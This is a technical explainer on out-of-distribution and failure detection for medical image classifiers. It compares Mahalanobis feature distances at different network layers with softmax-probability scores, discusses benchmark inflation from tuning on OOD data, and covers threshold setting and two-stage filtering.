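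The Mahalanobis score can use features from any layer. Averaging each feature map over all positions in the image gives one number per channel, and the means, covariance and distances are then computed as usual. The averaging dilutes anything that covers only a small part of the image.

### The best layer depends on the artefact

*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) reports the Mahalanobis score after every operation in a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The OOD images were X-rays with a grey square added over 5% to 10% of the image. Early layers detected the squares best, and the last hidden layer did poorly. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and layer weights that worked well for one artefact made detection of the other worse.

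They then tested two real shifts. For the first, they labeled pacemakers by hand in half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays without any medical devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD data. For the second, they trained only on men and used X-rays of women as OOD data. The AUROCs, averaged over five splits of the data, were as follows:

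| Detector | ResNet-18, pacemakers | ResNet-18, women | VGG16, pacemakers | VGG16, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| ODIN | 66.1% | 60.4% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
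| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Mahalanobis was slightly worse than MSP at the last hidden layer but 15 to 20 points better at the best layer. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether features or probabilities work better on the same network. The last row is an upper limit because it uses the layer that did best on the test data, and a hospital that doesn't know which shift to expect cannot choose a layer this way.

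Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths. They divided each network into four parts, combined the scores within each part, and flagged an X-ray if any of the four detectors did. On a ResNet-18 that had to detect both pacemakers and women's X-rays, this reached 71.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged), compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum over layers. They optimised the thresholds and weights using OOD data, so both figures are again upper limits.

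Flagging an image whenever any detector flags it also raises the false alarm rate. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of ordinary images, together they flag $1-0.95^4$, or about 18.5%, of them.

### Combining layers without OOD data

In *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simple average over layers is more reliable than using one layer. They trained networks to outline brain tumours in T1-weighted MRI, fitted the detectors on 200 further ID scans, and tested them on 7,796 scans from 20 kinds of OOD data.

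They also included 74 tumour scans from another hospital as a control. The network outlined these tumours as accurately as those in its own test set, so a useful detector should not flag them. An AUROC near 50% is therefore the best result in the last row of the table.

| Scans | Pooled Mahalanobis, one layer | Pooled Mahalanobis, all layers | FRODO, all layers | Spectrum, one layer | Spectrum, all layers |
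|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial faults, such as noise or motion | 89% | 92% | 95% | 86% | 92% |
| CT or another type of MRI | 97% | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Healthy brains and other diseases | 28% | 58% | 92% | 59% | 92% |
| Other body parts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control: tumours, another hospital | 42% | 40% | 45% | 56% | 84% |

FRODO averages each feature map to one number per channel, computes a Mahalanobis distance at every convolutional layer, and averages the distances. Pooled Mahalanobis keeps up to 10,000 numbers per layer, far too many to estimate a covariance matrix from 200 scans, which probably explains much of the method's weakness. Spectrum summarises each layer's features by their singular values and measures the distance to the nearest ID scan.

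Using all layers improved the overall AUROC of every method that Lambert and colleagues tested with and without all layers, but it did not help on every shift. For Spectrum, it lowered the AUROC on scans with ghosting, a repeated faint copy of the image, from 66% to 57%. Spectrum with all layers also scored most control scans as unusual, so its 92% on other diseases may partly come from detecting other hospitals' equipment. This is less likely for FRODO, which did not score the control scans as unusual. The choice of network also mattered, as FRODO's overall AUROC was 95% on one architecture and 86% on another.

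A plain average gives more influence to layers with more channels. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance at a layer with 64 channels averages 64 on ID images, with a standard deviation of about 11. With 512 channels, the average is 512 and the standard deviation is 32. An increase of 34 is therefore very unusual at the first layer, but ordinary at the second. Hong and colleagues describe a chest X-ray detector that divides each distance by the number of channels. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead standardise each layer's score before adding:

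$$S = \sum_l \frac{S_l - m_l}{s_l},$$

where $m_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score $S_l$ at layer $l$. They computed these on the training images. With a small training set, held-out ID images are safer, as they are for setting a threshold.

PRISM, Krumpl and colleagues' detector, combines features from different layers before computing any distance. It averages each layer's feature maps into a vector, scales that vector to unit length and joins the vectors from all the layers. It then finds the principal directions of the joined ID vectors. To score an input, it multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the input's vector that lies outside them. PRISM needs no OOD data, and with one fixed configuration it had the highest average AUROC in their tests on natural, medical and industrial images.

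Choosing a small set of layers in advance is harder. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the best combinations were similar for networks trained on the same data but differed widely between training sets. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) found that how well each layer worked also depended on the kind of image corruption. Noise harmed detection more at deep layers, while motion blur and changes in brightness harmed it more at early ones. *MM++* (2026) uses an entropy criterion to choose one intermediate layer and combines it with the penultimate layer, which takes much less computation than using all 12 layers of a vision transformer.

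### Why the MDSEns average is misleading

MDSEns, which had the highest near-OOD average in *OpenMIBOOD* (96.14%), differs from FRODO and PRISM in learning its layer weights partly from OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading because they depend so heavily on detecting changes in equipment. The tissue task shows this clearly:

| OOD tissue images | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | MDSEns |
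|---|---|---|
| New tumour type, same equipment (2 groups) | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| New tumour type, other equipment or staining (5 groups) | 65.3% | 99.5% |
| Same tumour type, another scanner (2 groups) | 58.6% | 99.2% |

MDSEns had an AUROC of 98.95% on domain 6a, where the tumour type, species, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but 71.50% on domain 5, where only the tumour type differed. Catching 95% of the domain 5 images would have meant rejecting 84% of ordinary ones, compared with 2% for domain 6a. The five groups with new equipment or staining raised the average AUROC on this task to 91.84%. A pathologist who wants a warning about unknown tumours on familiar equipment can expect an AUROC closer to 73%.

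Even 73% may be too optimistic, because the tuning pool included other images from the tumour groups in the test. Krumpl and colleagues found that the fitted weights varied greatly with the tuning data, favouring early layers for some tissue shifts, middle layers for some surgical ones and late layers for ImageNet. Even on ImageNet, tuning with SSB-hard gave different weights from tuning with NINCO.

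However, fitting on OOD data is unlikely to explain all of MDSEns's success. MDSEns detected the two groups in which only the scanner was new almost perfectly, even though neither was in the tuning pool. The pool did contain other groups with changed equipment, so tuning on it may have made the detector more sensitive to such changes in general. Surgical smoke was not in the pool either, and the AUROC was 84.43% for heavy smoke but only 45.67% for medium smoke.

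A late layer can also retain information about the scanner if the network was not trained on a narrow task. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) tested the last layer of a frozen, general-purpose vision transformer on the same tissue data. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 92.56% on the two scanner groups, compared with 58.60% for Mahalanobis on the penultimate layer of Gutbrod's trained classifier. The detectors and architectures also differ, but a general-purpose network seems to be an alternative to early layers.

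### How tuning can learn the dataset

Researchers who tune a detector on OOD images usually test it on other images from the same dataset. This rules out memorising individual images, but it doesn't show that the detector recognises anything beyond that dataset. Lee and Kang measured the difference by splitting each OOD dataset in half and fitting a detector in two ways:

- **Same dataset:** fit on one half of a dataset and test on the other half.
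- **Held-out dataset:** fit on halves of all the other OOD datasets and test on exactly the same images as before.

They call the gap between the two AUROCs the inflation. They ran the experiment on 11 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six:

| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, held out |
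|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Weights for 13 existing scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A small neural network on those 13 scores | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| A linear function of all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit beat VarRatio by 9.8 points on seen datasets but only 2.5 points on unseen ones. On CIFAR-100, it went from almost 14 points better than VarRatio on seen datasets to 6 points worse on unseen ones. The effect was larger at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, where the share of OOD images that the linear fit missed rose from 4.98% to 35.32% on ImageNet and from 26.20% to 79.84% on CIFAR-100.

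A geometric argument explains this. Rescale the features so that ID images have the same variance in every direction, and let $\Delta$ be the vector from the mean ID features to the mean features of one OOD dataset. A linear detector fitted on that dataset points along $\Delta$ and separates the two means by the full length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$. A detector fitted on other datasets points in their average direction. If the angle between that direction and $\Delta$ is $\theta$, the separation is only $\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$. The loss is therefore

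$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

Suppose that each of five OOD datasets lies 1 unit from the ID data along a direction that all five share, and 2 units along a direction of its own. The shared direction represents novelty, while the others represent things like a particular collection's subjects or lighting. A detector fitted on the dataset used for testing separates the means by $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24, which gives an AUROC of 94% if the scores are Gaussian. A detector fitted equally on the other four separates them by only 0.71, which gives 69%. Using the shared direction alone would give 76%, because the fit on four datasets also uses the directions peculiar to each of them, which don't help detect the fifth.

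Lee and Kang found that class identity was a major source of this problem. They fitted the same kind of linear model to each image's distances to all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. With the fixed order, the model can use information about which classes an OOD dataset happens to lie near. Sorting removes that information without changing the distances. It reduced the inflation from 8.33 to 3.11 points on ImageNet and from 16.83 to 6.83 on CIFAR-100.

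The number of fitted parameters mattered much less. Increasing it from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 input scores, raised the inflation on ImageNet only from 1.94 to 3.55 points. Adding more OOD datasets reduced the inflation, which was still falling when the benchmarks had no more datasets to add.

Tuning one constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate AUROC on average. For the constant in MahaVar, the two AUROCs were 89.40% and 89.41% on ImageNet, and 80.74% and 80.73% on CIFAR-100. The designated dataset is also one of the test datasets in each benchmark, so the tuning and test data were not fully separate. There was little reason to tune the constant, since VarRatio did about as well without one.

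MDSEns has only one weight per layer, and each layer's score uses the distance to the nearest class but not which class that is. Its inflation might therefore be closer to that of the small fits than to that of the linear fit on all features. Nobody seems to have measured this inflation on medical images by leaving out whole datasets.

### A validation procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a detector whose future OOD data are unknown:

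1. **List the expected shifts.** For a brain-scan classifier, these might be a new scanner, the wrong type of MRI, CT, and diseases missing from the training data. List the changes that the classifier should tolerate too, such as scans from another hospital that it handles well, and collect examples of both.
2. **Choose layers for those shifts.** Include early and middle layers for changes in equipment or image quality, and the penultimate layer for unseen classes. If it isn't clear which layers matter, standardise the scores from several depths and give them equal weight. Fix this choice before looking at the test results.
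3. **Set the threshold on held-out ID data.** Di Salvo and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of the scores on ID validation images. These images should come from patients who are not in the training set.
4. **Hold out whole OOD datasets.** If anything depends on OOD data, including the choice of layers, fit it on all but one dataset and test it on the last. Repeat this for every dataset. Datasets from the same hospital or scanner should be left out together, or the detector could still learn to recognise their common source.
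5. **Report each shift separately.** MaRS, the detector of Di Salvo and colleagues, had an average AUROC of 86.01%. The individual results ranged from 99.98% on unrelated cell images to 59.24% on unseen types of skin lesion.
6. **Repeat over training seeds.** This means retraining the classifier as well as the detector. Di Salvo and colleagues averaged three runs, but their main network was frozen, so the runs do not show how much results vary between trained classifiers. Lee and Kang trained each CIFAR-100 architecture three times. The inflation of the linear fit had a standard deviation of 1.55 points between seeds and 5.84 points between architectures, so it is worth testing a second architecture too.

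### A threshold from 200 images

Suppose a hospital has 200 held-out ID images and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. It sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so the detector flags ten of the images. The false-alarm rate on future ID images will probably not be exactly 5%, because another 200 images would have given a different threshold.

If the images are independent and future ID images come from the same distribution, the true rate at which the detector flags ID images follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 191. Its mean is 5.0%, and 95% of the probability lies between 2.4% and 8.4%.

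There is a 45% chance that the true rate is above 5%. If 5% is a strict limit, the hospital can use the fifth-highest score instead, which lowers this chance to 2.6%. The detector will then flag about 2.5% of ordinary images on average but miss more OOD images.

Running four detectors makes the estimate harder. To keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, each detector could flag only 1.25% of ordinary images, or two or three out of 200. It is simpler to standardise the four scores, take the largest for each image and set one threshold on the result.

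Medical images are often not independent. The 251 ID test images in the tissue benchmark come from just five slides, about 50 per slide. With $n$ images in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between images in the same group, the effective number of independent images is approximately

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is only 0.1, the 251 images provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. With a threshold at the second-highest of 42 scores, the true false-alarm rate would have a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 13%. Adding slides would narrow this range much faster than taking more images from the same five slides.

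## Detecting novel inputs and detecting wrong predictions

A threshold set on in-distribution images limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many of the accepted predictions are wrong. Flagging wrong predictions, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution, is a separate task called failure detection. Its AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong prediction as more suspicious than a random correct one.

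Even a perfect OOD detector can be poor at failure detection. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 ID images wrong and 30 of 100 OOD images wrong. A detector gives every OOD image a score of 1 and every ID image a score of 0, so its OOD AUROC is 100%. However, 70 of the 160 correct predictions also have a score of 1, and 10 of the 40 wrong ones have a score of 0, so its failure AUROC is only 65.6%. If the classifier made errors equally often on both groups, the failure AUROC would be 50%.

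### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the detection of novel inputs and of wrong predictions on the same networks. They sorted skin photographs by whether they contained a ruler, and breast ultrasound images by whether they contained annotations. Neither artefact helps with the diagnosis. They trained the skin networks to tell moles from other lesions, and the ultrasound networks to classify images as normal, benign or malignant. They used 90% of the 1,403 skin and 552 ultrasound images without artefacts for training and the rest as ID test data. The OOD data were 250 skin images with rulers and 228 annotated ultrasound images.

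They trained two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG16, with five seeds each, and tested 16 detectors. The ResNet-18 AUROCs for half of these detectors were as follows:

| Detector | Skin: OOD | Skin: errors | Ultrasound: OOD | Ultrasound: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Energy | 48.5% | 63.6% | 57.6% | 69.8% |
| ODIN | 64.6% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 67.4% |
| DICE | 68.5% | 67.8% | 58.0% | 70.9% |
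| Mahalanobis | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 80.7% | 61.7% | 77.4% | 53.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 70.2% | 57.1% | 62.7% | 50.5% |
| GRAM | 53.6% | 54.8% | 63.6% | 51.4% |

DICE computes the logits from only the most important weights in the classifier head, and GRAM compares correlations between feature channels with those in the training data. The figures for ODIN and DICE are upper limits, because Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned both on OOD data.

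Mahalanobis beat MSP by 27.6 points at detecting rulers and by 21.3 points at detecting annotations. It was worse at detecting errors, by 1.9 points on skin and by 13.6 points on ultrasound, where it was barely better than guessing. The pattern was the same with VGG16. Mahalanobis had an OOD AUROC of 72.5% on both tasks, compared with about 52% for MSP, but its failure AUROC was 4.2 points lower on skin and 10.2 points lower on ultrasound.

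The small difference on skin with ResNet-18 could be due to chance. There were about 390 test images, and if a quarter of the predictions were wrong, the failure AUROC would have a standard error of about three points. The ultrasound differences are harder to attribute to chance. The Mahalanobis scores in the table come from an early layer, which suits detecting rulers, but Anthony and Kamnitsas observed that the method was weak at detecting failures at every layer they tried.

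### How an artefact can raise confidence

Probability-based detectors missed the artefacts because the networks were often as confident on these images as on ordinary ones. To see how the artefact affected each prediction, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a copy of each of the 478 images with the artefact removed. They covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They did not use a generative model because it might have introduced another artefact or changed the correct diagnosis.

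A classifier may learn that a pattern of brightness usually goes with one diagnosis. If a ruler resembles that pattern, it raises the logit of that class. Suppose the "mole" logit is 1 higher than the "other" logit without the ruler, so the network predicts a mole with 73% probability. A ruler that adds 3 to the gap raises this to 98%, so the image looks more ordinary under MSP.

Now suppose that the gap without the ruler is −1, so the network would predict "other" with 73% probability. Adding the same ruler changes the prediction to "mole" with 88% probability. If the lesion really is a mole, the prediction is right only because of the ruler. A test of failure detection still counts the prediction as correct and gives a detector a better score for accepting it.

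In both datasets, Anthony and Kamnitsas found predictions that were right only because of the artefact. After MSP removed the least confident predictions, these made up a larger share of the remaining OOD predictions. This can inflate the failure AUROC, and the apparent reliability could disappear if, for example, a clinic started photographing every lesion with a ruler. The exact shares are uncertain because the edited copies only approximate what the camera or scanner would have recorded without the artefact.

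### Benchmarks that count errors

Feature distances are also weak at failure detection when the test data contain no added artefacts. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without deliberately adding unfamiliar inputs. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and the result held for two further architectures. Averaging several networks made the classifier more accurate but did not consistently improve the ranking of errors.

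One of the nine, TrustScore, uses distances between features. It divides the distance from the input to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class. It did well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where a two-dimensional map of the features showed less separation between the classes. Distances can therefore help detect errors when the classes are well separated.

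Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticised OOD benchmarks because most papers justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's errors but then test whether the detector can tell two datasets apart. These benchmarks penalise a detector for flagging an ID image even if the classifier got that image wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The figures below are for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. In the second row, the network was trained on broader categories, and the test images showed new members of those categories.

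| Test images | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.42% | 2.14% |
| New members of known categories | 7.00% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.90% | 8.34% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis performed best only on two of the three tests with new classes. A classifier has no correct label for an unseen class, so every prediction on such an image is wrong, and detecting novelty is the same as detecting errors. When the classes stay the same and only the images change, many predictions are still correct, and a detector that flags all the changed images also rejects those correct predictions.

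Rounding can make MSP look less effective than it is. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's failure AUROC was 85.85% with the softmax computed in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.90% in 64-bit arithmetic.

Even the best available score may be inadequate. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested nine scores on four biomedical tasks. None of the scores was a feature distance. For skin lesions, MSP had an AURC of 0.54% on ordinary test images but 49.3% on unseen subtypes of benign and malignant lesions. The best score on those subtypes still had an AURC of 45.5%.

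In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in fetal ultrasound. They trained networks to identify the body part in view, which was the task of interest, and others to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. They computed eight uncertainty scores from each network. Scores from the scanner networks were best at detecting images from other hospitals. But when they used the scores to decide which body-part predictions to withhold, the remaining predictions were generally more accurate with scores from the body-part networks. The classifier can still be right about an image from a different scanner, so a different scanner alone is a poor reason to withhold its prediction.

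### What distances add to probabilities

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why feature distances often add little to MSP. A distance predicts errors mostly by measuring how clearly an image belongs to one class, and the classifier head already uses that information. In their tests, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over all classes raised the failure AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP.

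The distance that still helped used the directions outside the main ones, as the Residual score does. Their detector, CANARY, measures the distance there to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It then compares both signals with correctly classified validation images. Let $q_{\text{MSP}}$ be the share of those images with a top probability no higher than the new image's, and $q_{\text{res}}$ the share with a larger distance. With the sign reversed so that higher means more suspicious, the score is

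$$S_{\text{CANARY}} = -w\ln q_{\text{MSP}} - (1-w)\ln q_{\text{res}}.$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ on ordinary validation images, so tuning needs no OOD data. They tested ImageNet networks on corrupted images, unusually difficult photographs and artistic renditions of known classes. The average failure AUROCs were as follows:

| Network | Mahalanobis | MSP | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 42.31% | 85.37% | 85.45% |
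| ConvNeXt-B | 80.70% | 85.31% | 85.76% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 77.56% | 83.18% | 84.06% |

CANARY's gains over MSP were small, though larger where MSP was weaker. Its main advantage is that it is safe to add, since it matched or beat MSP in 379 of 385 tests across five networks, and its largest loss was 0.02 points. It cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

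### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither family of detectors measures whether an input comes from another distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, and probability-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose.

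In one of their examples, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. This task didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so dogs got almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Probability-based scores, which measure the classifier's uncertainty, fail for a different reason. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that these scores distinguished such photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

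The error of a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features gives an estimate of the error that no feature-based detector could avoid. Even with a very large DINOv2 network, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of 100% on unseen classes that resembled ImageNet's. The Mahalanobis score did worse, partly because it also used irrelevant feature directions. Using OOD data to select the best directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions selected for one OOD dataset could make detection of another worse.

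Modelling the training data better doesn't solve this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

and ID data alone cannot determine $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. ID values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that flags values far from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of 85.5%. The best detector simply flags high values and reaches 92.1%. But if the OOD mean were −2, that detector's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the first would still have 85.5%. A distance score gives up some accuracy on any particular shift so that it doesn't have to guess the direction.

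One reply to the objection is that a detector can be useful without computing the probability that an input is OOD. The brain-scan detectors that separated CT from MRI without error used only distances. No such detector will work for every shift, as the objection implies, but this doesn't mean the whole approach is flawed. The 5-point estimate isn't a strict limit either, because a nonlinear classifier or features from an earlier layer might separate some of the remaining images.

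Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned memos that were supposed to be OOD, but memos were among the classes the network had learned. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Faulty tests don't explain all the failures, however, because the correctly built tests had the same kind of gap that Li and colleagues describe. A classifier trained with OOD labels had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels closed the gap.

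Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already argued for the likelihood ratio, the first fraction on the right-hand side of the formula, as a principled method. Li and colleagues agree that this is the right quantity to estimate, but estimating it requires a model of the OOD data. Li and colleagues tried adding an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

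Failure-detection benchmarks suggest that, in many applications, whether to trust a prediction matters more than where the image came from. A classifier's uncertainty about the known classes helps answer that question, although it is poor evidence that an input is novel.

### Two filters in sequence

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both families because they reject different images. Their procedure has two stages:

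1. Compute the Mahalanobis score and reject the image if it exceeds a threshold set on held-out ID images.
2. If the image passes, compute the MSP score and reject the prediction if that exceeds its own threshold.

The classifier's prediction is kept only if the image passes both stages. Domain filtering has the same structure but uses a second network for the first stage, whereas ViM combines the two kinds of signal into one score.

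A second filter can add false alarms, as can combining detectors at several depths. If each stage alone keeps 95% of ID images, the two together keep 95% if they reject the same images and 90% if their rejections have no images in common.

With fixed thresholds, the order of the two stages doesn't change which images pass, but it determines the recorded reason for a rejection. A technician can check images rejected at the first stage for a wrong scan type or a new device, while a clinician reviews those rejected at the second.

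This invented example has 1,000 ordinary images and 100 images with rulers. Each filter rejects a different 50 ordinary images. The feature filter rejects 60 of the ruler images. The probability filter rejects 10, including six that the feature filter also rejects.

| Filter | Ordinary images kept (wrong) | Ruler images kept (wrong) | Error rate | Images to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100) | 100 (30) | 11.8% | 0 |
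| Features only | 950 (95) | 40 (12) | 10.8% | 110 |
| Probabilities only | 950 (74) | 90 (25) | 9.5% | 60 |
| Both | 900 (69) | 36 (10) | 8.4% | 164 |

The combination has the lowest error rate and keeps the fewest ruler images, but it sends the most images for review. A fair comparison would also include a stricter probability filter that rejects 164 images. That filter might lower the error rate just as much, though it would probably keep more ruler images.

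The same caution applies to the results of Anthony and Kamnitsas. With VGG16, MSP alone made the accepted predictions more accurate but hardly reduced the share of OOD images. Mahalanobis alone removed more OOD images, but the predictions it accepted could be less accurate than the original set, even on ID images. The combination improved accuracy and left fewer predictions influenced by artefacts, but rejected more images. Anthony and Kamnitsas set both thresholds at the 75th percentile of the ID scores. If each filter kept 75% of ID images, the two together kept between 50% and 75%. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from rejecting more images.

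Li and colleagues found that combining feature-based and probability-based detectors doesn't reliably improve OOD detection itself. Summing normalized Mahalanobis and MSP scores helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on plant and animal photographs or on unseen classes similar to ImageNet's. Combining the scores can't recover information missing from both the features and the probabilities.

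### When one filter is enough

If inputs are unlikely to change and the aim is to catch errors, a probability filter is usually enough. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary images. Combining MSP and entropy gave a failure AUROC of 92.35%, and adding a simple feature distance lowered it to 88.14%. When the acceptance rule had to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, entropy alone accepted 84.82% of the images, while the combination that included distance accepted 80.61%. The experiment used only one network and one seed. The distance also ignored correlations between features, so a better one might do less harm. In *A Systematic Analysis*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple probability-based scores were the best at detecting ordinary errors, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

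A feature filter is enough for detecting a change in the data, such as a new scanner, if nobody uses its score to decide which predictions to trust. Wong and colleagues also distinguish monitoring a system, where OOD detection matters most, from referring uncertain cases to a clinician, where the accuracy of the accepted predictions matters most.

Using both filters makes sense when a hospital needs to catch ordinary errors and wants no automatic diagnosis of unfamiliar images, even if many of those diagnoses would be correct. But if the classifier is accurate on images from a new scanner, the feature filter may reject many correct predictions. The hospital should first test the classifier on labeled images from that scanner. If it remains accurate, the hospital should add some of those images to the ID data used to fit the feature filter and set its threshold.
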